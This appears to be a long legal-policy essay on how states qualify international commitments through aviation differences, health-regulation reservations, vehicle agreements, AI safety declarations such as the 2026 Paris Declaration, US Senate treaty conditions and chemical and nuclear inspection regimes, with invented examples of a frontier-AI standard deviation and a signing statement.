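ICAO's audits give indirect reason to doubt that states' lists of differences are accurate. Auditors ask each state a standard set of questions about its laws, inspectors and procedures, and the share of satisfactory answers is its "effective implementation". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average of 68.67 per cent for audit activities from 2022 to 2024, and 56.05 per cent for accident investigation. These figures measure safety oversight, not reporting, so they cannot show how many differences are missing. Still, a state that fails nearly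 a third of the questions may well have trouble keeping its list accurate.

Much of the problem is workload. ICAO lists shortages of money, staff, technology and training among the obstacles. In July 2025, officials from 15 European states held a workshop on how to track the standards against national law when several agencies share the work, as ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) records. (ECAC is the European Civil Aviation Conference.)

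Even well-staffed administrations sometimes notify differences late. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) covers ten cases in which EU law differed from new ICAO standards. In eight of them, EU countries could report the difference on time. The other two concerned aeronautical charts and information. The EU had expected to change its law before the standards became applicable on 28 November 2024, but its aviation safety agency fell behind with the drafting. The Council endorsed the notification three weeks after that date. During those weeks, ICAO's records would not have shown that EU law differed from the standards.

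The Commission also tried to report departures from ICAO's recommended practices, which are weaker than standards. The Council removed those departures because the decision it was acting under covered only standards. This was lawful, since Article 38 doesn't require such reports either, but it left other countries with less information. If a future AI standard put important safeguards into "recommendations" under a similar reporting rule, states could depart from them without notifying others.

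### The health regulations: silence binds

The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries detect and report outbreaks, use an opt-out system. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Health Assembly adopts such regulations by vote.

For example, on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted amendments that added, among other things, a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, which gave them ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or make a reservation. A state that did neither was bound when the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. A rejection or reservation that arrives after the deadline has no effect.

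The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the text was vague and threatened American sovereignty over health policy. The WHO says the regulations leave such decisions to governments. The US government had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but its departure would not take effect until January 2026. If it had not responded, the amendments would have bound it in the meantime.

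Other states cannot contest a rejection, but they can object to a reservation. Under ordinary treaty law each state objects separately, whereas the regulations set out a collective procedure. The WHO's Director-General circulates the reservation, and the other parties have six months to object. Unless at least a third of the 196 parties object, or about 65, the reservation stands for everyone. If enough do, the reserving state has three months to consider withdrawing it. If it refuses, the Health Assembly can reject the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' object and purpose, and the regulations then do not take effect for that state until it withdraws the reservation.

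This produces one answer for all parties, but the threshold is high. The United States attached a reservation to the 2005 regulations to protect its federal system, and far fewer than a third of states objected. The procedure also creates an odd incentive to reject more than necessary, because a state that fears an adverse vote on a narrow reservation can instead reject the whole set of amendments, which other states cannot block.

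Under the health regulations, a country that misses the deadline is bound by default, whereas aviation authorities can report late and still inform others. Ten months is also short for a parliament that must first approve new obligations. The period was eighteen months until the Assembly shortened it by an amendment adopted in 2022. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that amendment and so kept the longer period. A government running out of time can file a rejection as a precaution and withdraw it once its parliament agrees, since the regulations allow withdrawal at any time.

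### The vehicle agreements: choosing which rules to apply

Two UN agreements on vehicle standards, from 1958 and 1998, let states choose which rules to adopt. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva develops the rules for both.

When a country joins the 1958 agreement, it can declare which existing regulations it will not apply. The parties adopt new regulations by a four-fifths majority, and each party then has six months to give notice that it disagrees. A party that does so is not bound, and if more than a fifth disagree, the regulation does not enter into force for anyone. A party that lets the six months pass is bound once the regulation enters into force, so here too a country can become bound through inattention, although the party can later stop applying the regulation with a year's notice.

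Countries opt in for market access. A party that applies a regulation must accept the approvals that other parties grant under it. If Germany and Japan both apply the regulation on brakes, Japan cannot demand a second test of a braking system that Germany has approved. The agreement has no equivalent of the "modified" adoption because an approval is useful abroad only if everyone has tested against the same text.

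The 1998 agreement was designed for countries that would not accept foreign approvals. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and China have both joined it but have never joined the 1958 agreement. The parties establish global technical regulations by consensus. A party that votes for a regulation must start its domestic procedure for adopting it and report on progress. The party may still decide not to adopt the regulation, but it must explain why.

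A country that must start the process of adopting a regulation has no duty to finish it. The parties established a global regulation on protecting pedestrians in November 2008 with American support, but the US road safety agency did not propose a national rule based on it until September 2024, almost sixteen years later. Regular reports may show that a country is late, but they put little pressure on it.

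#### Automated driving

International law has come closest to binding safety rules for a particular kind of AI in automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157, under the 1958 agreement, has applied since January 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

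A much broader regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, has been in preparation under both agreements. The Forum's working party on automated vehicles completed the drafts in January 2026 and sent them on for a vote scheduled for June. States have six months to disagree, so a regulation adopted in June under the 1958 agreement could bind them from about January 2027 at the earliest. The version under the 1998 agreement would not bind any manufacturer until a country wrote it into national law.

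The drafts resemble what many people want for frontier models. A manufacturer would need an audited system for managing safety and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. It would also have to monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety problems. Regulators can apply these requirements to cars because approval authorities already exist and a car is a defined product with a defined task. A general-purpose model has no defined task, which makes a safety case much harder to write. The choice of two agreements could carry over to AI more easily. Countries willing to rely on each other's evaluations could bind themselves to do so, while the rest worked from a common text under their own procedures.

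### A difference notice for a frontier-model standard

Suppose ISO and IEC publish a standard for evaluating frontier models in 2028. The standard is invented, as is its number, ISO/IEC 00000. Clause 9.2 requires a developer to report a serious incident to the national authority within 72 hours of discovering it. Our government likes the standard, but its new AI Incidents Act gives developers ten working days. Its standards body adopts the text as XYZ 9999 and publishes this notice:

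> XYZ 9999:2029, *Evaluation of frontier AI models*, is a modified adoption (MOD) of ISO/IEC 00000:2028. In the first sentence of clause 9.2, it replaces "within 72 hours" with "within 10 working days". This is less protective than the international standard, but section 8 of the AI Incidents Act requires the report to identify the cause of the incident, and developers can rarely do this within 72 hours. After that sentence, it adds a requirement that is more exacting than the international standard: "If the incident endangers life, the developer shall also telephone the AI Safety Office within 24 hours." All other clauses are identical, including the test methods and the definition of a serious incident. This deviation applies from 1 March 2029, and the government will review it by 1 March 2031.

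The line on direction is an addition to Guide 21's format and follows aviation's categories. It lets readers see that the deadline is weaker, which the label alone would not show.

A foreign regulator can conclude from the notice that evaluation results from this country should be comparable with results from elsewhere, because the test methods are unchanged. Incident reports are not comparable, because the reporting deadlines differ. If a developer discovers an incident at nine o'clock on Monday 5 March 2029, the international deadline expires on Thursday morning, while the national one runs until Monday 19 March. During those eleven days, an empty incident register in this country is very little evidence that no incident has occurred. A regulator whose own market uses the same model might therefore require the developer to report to it directly within 72 hours.

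Companies can also work out whether they comply with both rules. A developer that reports every incident in writing within 72 hours meets the international standard and the national deadline for written reports, but would breach the national rule if it failed to telephone about a danger to life. A developer that follows only the national rule could miss the international deadline by well over a week.

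Stating the reason also lets the regulator discuss it. Developers may need two weeks to find a cause, but they can report sooner that something has happened. If parliament split the report into a short early notice and a later analysis, the state could withdraw the deviation.

The notice cannot show whether developers obey the rule, whether the AI Safety Office acts on what it receives, or whether the office would pass a warning abroad. It also doesn't show limits that lie outside the standard. Our government could have adopted the text unchanged, with the label IDT, and then exempted developers from clause 9.2 by statute. Guide 21 would not have required it to disclose the exemption, because the guide does not apply to legislation. A regulator that wants to know how far it can rely on a foreign standard also has to read the law that refers to it.

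If the government made XYZ 9999 compulsory, it would also have to consider notifying the WTO under Article 2.9. The longer deadline is easier for foreign developers to meet, but the 24-hour call is the stricter part of the change and might draw comments.

The same disagreement would end differently depending on the regime behind the standard. Under rules like those for aviation, the government could keep its ten working days as long as it reported them, and a late report would leave others misinformed for a while. Under rules like those of the 1958 vehicle agreement, it would have to accept the 72 hours or give up the regulation and the foreign approvals that come with it. Under rules like those for health, it could file a reservation to clause 9.2, but only before the deadline. If it missed the deadline, for example because the responsible official had changed jobs and nobody opened the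 letter, the country would be bound to the other parties by a 72-hour rule that its own statute contradicts.

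## Signing a political declaration with a statement of position

A government joins a political declaration only by endorsing it, not by letting a deadline pass, and endorsement creates no legal obligation. Governments still bargain over individual words in these declarations, publish statements to narrow them, and sometimes refuse to sign.

### Why states limit texts that do not bind them

Declarations build on one another, so a government that accepts a phrase in one will find it hard to oppose in the next. The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 cites the earlier work it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the September Call.

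Courts can use political texts to interpret treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter takes account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, even if those agreements are not treaties themselves. If every party to a frontier-testing treaty endorsed a declaration that "release" includes a developer's internal use, a court could read the treaty that way. One state's refusal may be enough to prevent this. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. The International Court of Justice held that resolutions passed without the support of all parties, and of Japan in particular, were not an agreement on how to interpret the whaling convention.

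Resolutions of the UN General Assembly can also be evidence of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to find that a series of resolutions established a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against several of them or abstained.

A government can also defend a limit more easily at home if it declared the limit when it signed than if it introduced it after an opposition politician asked who had tested the army's models.

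### When a statement can bind the state that makes it

A state can bind itself by a public statement alone. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year the French president and his ministers announced that France would end those tests after its 1974 series. They did so in a communiqué, at press conferences and at the UN. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held that these statements legally bound France, and concluded by nine votes to six that there was nothing left for it to decide.

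According to the Court, a public statement creates an obligation if the state intends to be bound by it. The promise can be oral or written, and other states do not have to accept it or give anything in return. But the Court also said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly. That caution worked against New Zealand in 1995, when it tried to reopen its case over French plans for underground tests. The Court dismissed the request because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

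A chamber of the Court was stricter in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's findings even if the border ran through its capital. The chamber held that the remark did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement instead. In 2006 the International Law Commission concluded that a unilateral declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific.

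Most statements of position reduce what a state has promised, so they carry little of this risk. The risk arises when a government promises something else in place of what it has excluded. Suppose the prime minister of our example government, which has classified models, provinces and no testing body, defends an exemption for the army by announcing that "from 1 January 2028, no company will release a frontier model here until a public institute has tested it". Another government could argue that this announcement is binding, because it is public, specific and dated, and the prime minister has the authority to commit the state. The prime minister could avoid that argument by describing the plan as an intention and adding that the statement creates no legal obligations.

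### The limits written into the Paris Declaration

The simplest way to limit a declaration is to negotiate a few qualifying words into the common text, so that the limit applies to all signatories. The table lists the main commitments in the Paris Declaration, as the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it, and the words that qualify them.

| Commitment | Qualifying words | Room they leave |
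|---|---|---|
| Ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards | Standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | Each state chooses the standards, and a state that has none has nothing to enforce |
| Developers support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | A developer can argue that the risk is low or that its present arrangements are enough |
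| Publish the findings of evaluations in a standard format | "non-sensitive" findings | No definition of what is sensitive |
| Developers install ways to shut models down | Operations "within their control" | Copies of a model that other people run fall outside |
| Share information on serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements | No duty to report any particular incident |
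| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Concerns about "systemic risks on reasonable grounds" | Governments still have to provide the channels |

The choice of verb also limits a commitment. Governments "commit" to the whistleblower channels but only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers from the two countries similarly "committed to explore collaboration" in "potential areas" including the testing of advanced AI, a promise they could keep by holding one meeting.

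The phrase about national authorities does the most to accommodate different legal systems, because it lets a country with its own testing law apply that law and a small country recognise a foreign or international standard. It might cause problems for a federation, however, because a provincial regulator is not obviously a "national" authority.

The shutdown commitment is firmer than the rest because developers accept it without the qualifier "where appropriate". It also covers training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's AI convention largely leaves out.

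Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories set no shared risk limits, or levels of danger they would all treat as unacceptable. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions either. President Emmanuel Macron had presented the outcome more favourably, as a set of commitments on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers.

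CeSIA has a good case on testing and incident reports, where a signatory could change nothing and still claim to have kept its commitments. Its criticism is weaker on whistleblower channels, because anyone can check in a year whether a government has opened one, although a government that hasn't faces no consequences.

### Who signed in Paris

Official lists of the signatories disagree. The Dutch ministry names nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six:

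- Bahrain
- Canada
- Finland
- France
- the Netherlands
- Norway

The Dutch version has the later date, 10 November, but its count of nine signatories is almost certainly too high. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the French presidency, reports that leaders from eight countries besides France joined the video call at which Macron presented the text. Those eight countries and France make up the Dutch list. The report also names the same six signatories as Canada does, so the Dutch ministry seems to have counted every participant as a signatory.

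Japan's government has confirmed that it did not join. For Britain, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's part in the call but does not mention a signature. Both countries are therefore best regarded as participants.

The Canadian list also contains four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that signed although the Japanese government declined to. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed by 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the call.

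The wording differs between official copies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is the host's version, lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch copy. The Canadian copy doesn't, possibly because Ottawa published an earlier draft. The difference could matter to a government that worries about foreign inspectors.

A treaty's depositary would normally prevent such confusion, but a political declaration rarely has one. The February 2025 summit statement had the same problem on a smaller scale. The Prime Minister of Canada lists Cambodia as a signatory, while dig.watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* leaves it out and counts Estonia twice. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the first AI summit, held in Britain, uses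 the more modest heading "countries represented".

### Japan's national statement

A government can explain its position in an accompanying national statement, in its own words and at any length. The statement is easy to issue because the other signatories do not have to agree to it, but this also means that they have not accepted the limit it declares.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi published such a statement on the evening of the Paris meeting. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces it in full. Takaichi told the other leaders that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that there could be various ways to achieve it, including different ways of supervising models. She wanted further international discussion of how to promote innovation while dealing with the risks. She also offered closer cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, drawing on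 Japan's AI Safety Institute.

A signatory could have made Takaichi's statement, because the declaration already leaves the choice of standards to national authorities, but Japan did not sign. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that the government was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage.

Kihara's reason is about timing more than any particular commitment. Takaichi had said that Japan was reviewing its AI law and hoped to host an AI summit soon. She also promoted the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023. A government in that position may not want to endorse another country's framework just before it proposes its own. Japan can still sign later because the Paris text remains open to new endorsements.

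### Footnotes and passages about one country

Negotiators use a footnote when a word in the text would commit a party to more than it accepts. Since 2012, an agreed footnote has allowed Serbia and Kosovo to attend the same regional meetings by stating that the name "Kosovo" is without prejudice to positions on its status. A footnote can also limit the scope of a whole text. One attached to the February 2025 statement confines it to civil uses of AI, so a government with military models could sign without mentioning them.

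A footnote on terminology might have helped some signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. In it, the United States and nine partners agreed on 15 November 2026 to protect the supply chains behind AI. President Donald Trump had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (The National, 2026) quotes passages of the declaration that refer to "SI supply chains". Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A partner whose own laws refer to artificial intelligence could ask for a footnote saying that the two terms mean the same thing in the declaration. Otherwise someone could later argue that the commitments cover only the most advanced systems, or none that exist yet.

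The common text can also record one country's dissent openly. At the Hamburg summit in 2017, the G20 leaders issued a joint communiqué that took note of the American decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and recorded that the other members considered the agreement irreversible. Governments may need this approach again in 2027, when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact should ensure that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

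### Explanations of vote and disassociation

At the United Nations, a delegation can explain its vote before or after casting it, and the explanation goes into the official record. If the General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, delegations can explain their positions instead. The Assembly's rules bar a state from explaining its vote on a resolution it proposed, so a government with doubts about a resolution has reason to hesitate before sponsoring it.

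Explanations are most informative when a state votes no, because the vote alone does not show whether the state opposes the aim or the method. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. India, one of the four, explained that the discussion belonged in the existing talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which showed that it objected to the forum rather than to discussing such weapons.

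The United States went further in February 2026, when it voted against appointing the 40 members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Changing the list of members would not have met that objection, so other governments learned that there was little point in bargaining over the list.

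When delegations want to avoid a vote, they often limit a resolution's scope. The UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, applies only to the non-military domain and passed without a vote.

A state that can accept most of a text may disassociate itself from one paragraph, letting the resolution pass while putting on record that it does not accept that paragraph. This is stronger than explaining how it reads the paragraph, because it withholds agreement altogether. It would also make it harder for a court to treat the paragraph as accepted by all states. States can also disassociate themselves from whole documents, as Argentina did in September 2024 with the UN's Pact for the Future, whose annex on digital cooperation called for the AI panel.

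When governments disassociate themselves from parts of a resolution, they weaken the consensus behind it. If twenty governments each reject a different paragraph, the resolution passes but hardly any of it has everyone's support.

### Refusing to sign

Refusing to sign gives a government the most freedom but the least influence over how others apply the text. Other states also learn little from a refusal unless the government explains it. When the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the February 2025 statement, the Americans gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported. A British spokesperson told The Guardian that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open'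 approach to AI*.

Britain objected that the text did too little, and a statement of position could not have fixed that, because a government can narrow a commitment on its own but needs the other signatories' agreement to add one. Others thought the two governments had misjudged their interests. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, called the refusal to sign a missed opportunity, because the summit had turned away from what he considers speculative fears of AI escaping human control. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, both countries endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives.

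A state's absence from a declaration can be brief. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was missing from the first list of signatories to the September Call, published on 21 September, but a later list included it. The Call is easier to join than the Paris Declaration because the leaders who sign it mostly ask companies to act and promise little themselves.

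If an important state refuses to sign a joint text, the chair may publish a summary instead. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted the group to set up a high-level body to test advanced models and share information on incidents. The United States would not join the other six members in a joint statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe. A White House official called the French plan vague and worried about bureaucracy. On 20 October, France published a summary in its own name. The summary keeps the proposal under discussion, but France cannot cite it as a G7 agreement.

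The American position is based partly on principle. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*. But his administration was discussing AI safety directly with China. VOA (2026) reported that, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for 19 November in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. An emergency mechanism for serious incidents, which Bessent had discussed with China's vice-premier in September, was not yet operating. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting led to any written commitment on AI safety. When only two governments are negotiating, each can insist on changing a phrase it dislikes, so neither has much need for a separate statement.

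### A statement on the Paris Declaration

Suppose our government now wants to endorse the Paris Declaration. The text has no exclusion for defence. The word "non-sensitive" lets the government keep test results secret, but it doesn't settle whether outsiders should test the army's models in the first place. The promise to whistleblowers might also conflict with the country's secrecy laws. The government could publish this statement when it signs:

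> We endorse the declaration as a statement of policy. Neither the declaration nor this statement creates legal obligations for us. We do not understand the declaration to cover activities that protect national defence or security. People who handle classified information can raise concerns with the Inspector-General for Defence, and the law protects them from retaliation. We understand "competent national authorities" to include provincial regulators. We do not yet have a public body that can test frontier models. Until we do, we intend to rely on evaluations by partner institutes, and we plan to publish a progress report by the end of 2028.

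The first two sentences make it very hard to argue that the government meant to bind itself the way France did in 1974. The sentence on defence covers a general category, so it does not reveal whether the army has any frontier models.

The sentence on provinces interprets the text, and other signatories can accept it without giving anything up. The passage on testing discloses a weakness that they would probably discover anyway, and it may lead them to offer help. Burnham has already proposed sharing the British AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries.

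The statement does not address the shutdown commitment, because that duty falls on developers and the government does not object to it. The government also does not need to repeat that it will choose its own safety standards, because the common text already allows this.

Since the declaration has no depositary, the government should send the statement to the French presidency and ask it to link to the statement beside the country's name. The government should also publish the statement at home, with a dated copy of the exact text it endorsed.

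## Carrying the limits into domestic law, inspections and reports

After a government declares a limit abroad, its ministries, companies and courts have to apply it, but they work from domestic law and may never read the declaration. If domestic law provides less than the government promised in the declaration, the other parties may not find out until an inspector is refused entry.

### Writing the limit into a statute

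A reservation changes a state's duties to other states without any statute, but the state usually needs one to carry out the duties that remain. In our invented example, a government's reservation to a testing treaty lets a defence ministry unit, rather than an independent evaluator, test models that the armed forces use solely for classified defence purposes. Its Testing Act must therefore require companies to submit all other models for independent testing and give the ministry's unit the power to keep a model out of service. The Act must also apply the ordinary rules to a military model before a contractor sells a version of it to a bank, and make a named minister responsible for the review that the reservation promises by 31 December 2030.

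The safest exemption clause copies the wording of the reservation. If parliament instead exempted "any model supplied to the armed forces", a company that sold the army a few hundred licences for its ordinary AI office assistant could skip the independent test. The company would be acting lawfully at home, and courts in a country like the United Kingdom would apply the statute. But the state would be in breach of the treaty, because the reservation does not cover office assistants.

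A statute can also protect a constitutional principle without reducing the commitment. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act let the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, inspect business premises. The Office must apply for a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. The judge promptly checks that any coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. A government whose constitution forbids warrantless searches could use a similar procedure.

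It is best to settle these details before ratifying. Switzerland, which has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, was still at this stage in September 2026, when a Zurich conference was due to discuss Swiss implementation and ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

### How the US Senate attaches limits

The United States has an unusually elaborate practice of limiting treaties. The president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and the Senate can attach terms to its consent. These terms include conditions as well as reservations, understandings and declarations, which lawyers call RUDs.

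Reservations have their usual meaning here, and an understanding is the American name for an interpretative declaration. A declaration states a policy, often on the treaty's effect in American courts. A condition is addressed to the president, who might have to certify something to Congress before depositing the ratification. The other parties may never receive such a condition, but if it reduces a treaty obligation, it counts as an attempted reservation.

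The Senate often declares a treaty "non-self-executing", which means that courts cannot apply it as domestic law until Congress passes a statute. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared the Covenant's main articles non-self-executing. If the government violates an American's rights under those articles, that person must therefore base any lawsuit on something else, such as the Constitution or a federal statute.

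Courts can reach the same result without a declaration. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to inform dozens of Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation, but held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without a statute and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

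Supporters of declaring treaties non-self-executing argue that it keeps lawmaking with Congress, including the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties. Critics reply that it lets a government take credit for joining a treaty while leaving people with no way to enforce it. The critics have a good point when Congress passes no statute to implement the treaty. When it does, a non-self-executing treaty can work as well as any other. The United Kingdom handles all its treaties this way.

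If the United States ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Senate could probably add such a declaration even though Article 34 bans nearly all reservations, because the declaration would not change the country's obligations to other parties. Under that declaration, a person refused a flat by an AI system could not sue under the convention, but the government would still have to provide the remedies that Article 14 requires, through existing law or a new statute.

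### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, visit military and industrial sites. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another party's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours.

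Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles. It allows reservations to the annexes, which contain the detailed inspection rules, if the reservations are compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

The United States signed the convention in January 1993 but did not ratify it for more than four years. In 1996 *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, from the Committee on Foreign Relations, recommended consent with 7 conditions and 11 declarations, but the full Senate did not vote before that year's election. By April 1997 time was short, because the convention would enter into force on the 29th whether or not the United States ratified it.

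On 17 April Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the convention, submitted a new resolution with many more conditions. The Senate amended and adopted it a week later (U.S. Senate, 1997). The official record of the debate, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, shows that the senators followed a sequence the parties had arranged in advance. They rejected the resolution by voice vote, reconsidered it at once and approved the first 28 conditions together. They then voted to remove five further conditions, which supporters considered unacceptable.

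The final vote was 74 to 26. Clinton (1997) wrote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the 28 conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". He promised to implement them without prejudice to his constitutional powers, and the United States ratified the convention on 25 April.

#### Samples that may not leave the country

In one condition, the Senate asserted its right to attach reservations despite Article XXII. Another required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory.

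Samples matter because traces in a pipe or in the soil can show what a plant has produced. Inspectors analyse them on site where possible, but the convention's verification annex also allows them to send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories. The United States told the other parties about its limit when it ratified, and tied the limit to the annex, so it could argue that Article XXII allowed it.

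The limit's compatibility with the convention's purpose is debatable. The OPCW has approved laboratories in the United States, so samples can still be analyzed away from the site. But the laboratory would belong to the country under suspicion, so in a serious dispute other governments might not believe a clean result.

#### The president's power to refuse

In October 1998 the U.S. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which put the convention into effect. Much of the Act does what the convention requires. It designates a national authority to deal with the OPCW, sets civil and criminal penalties, and allows the government to revoke offenders' export privileges. The Act also repeats the ban on sending samples abroad.

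Section 307 goes further than anything the United States had told the other parties. Printed in the U.S. Code as *National security exception*, it lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The section covers commercial plants as well as military bases. A possible threat is enough, and the president does not have to offer the inspectors anything in return. The opening words call for consistency with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the section does not assign anyone to check this. The next section requires the president to report to Congress every year on inspections, in classified and unclassified form.

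The convention already lets a host state protect secrets during a challenge inspection through managed access, which means inspection under agreed restrictions. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. Section 307 therefore adds something only where the president wants to refuse all access, which the convention does not allow in a challenge inspection.

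Section 307 was never part of the American ratification, so the other parties had no reservation to object to. Refusing access under the section would breach the convention whenever the convention required that access, but the section's mere existence is harder to challenge.

Section 307 seems to have had little practical effect so far. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and there is no well-known case of a president using the section. Supporters could add that the Senate would not have reached a two-thirds majority without strong protection for military secrets. That helps explain the 1997 conditions, but it is less useful for section 307, which Congress added after the country had ratified.

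Critics feared that other countries would copy the limits. Arms-control analysts have usually cited India as the example, for its similar ban on exporting samples. A government that planned to hide a weapons programme could also cite the American statute when it turned inspectors away, and Washington would be in a poor position to protest.

The United States was also late. Congress passed the Act eighteen months after the convention became binding on the country, and American chemical companies did not submit their declarations until 2000. Inspectors had been visiting companies in other countries since 1997.

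The Supreme Court later narrowed the 1998 Act in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal prosecutors had used the Act to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Act's definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to cover the case, but the Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the Act to cover purely local crimes. The ruling does little harm to the convention, because the state could prosecute Bond for assault, but it shows that a government cannot fully predict how its courts will interpret an implementing statute.

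### The Additional Protocol with the nuclear inspectors

In the Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States put its national-security limit in the agreement itself.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. The United States nevertheless offered in 1967 to open its civilian facilities, partly to answer complaints from West Germany and Japan that inspections would burden only their companies.

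After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997 that gave it more information and wider access. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, accepting the model's provisions but adding an exclusion to Article 1. The US version does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to locations and information associated with them. Article 1 also gives the United States the right to use managed access to protect such activities.

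Under the model text, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety rules or prevent the spread of information useful for building weapons. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do the work needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The Senate consented to the protocol in March 2004, on condition that the president certify that rules for using the exclusion and managed access would be ready in time. In December 2006, Congress passed an implementing act that excluded defence and energy department sites of direct national security significance from the places open to inspection, as the protocol already allowed. The protocol entered into force in January 2009, more than ten years after it was signed.

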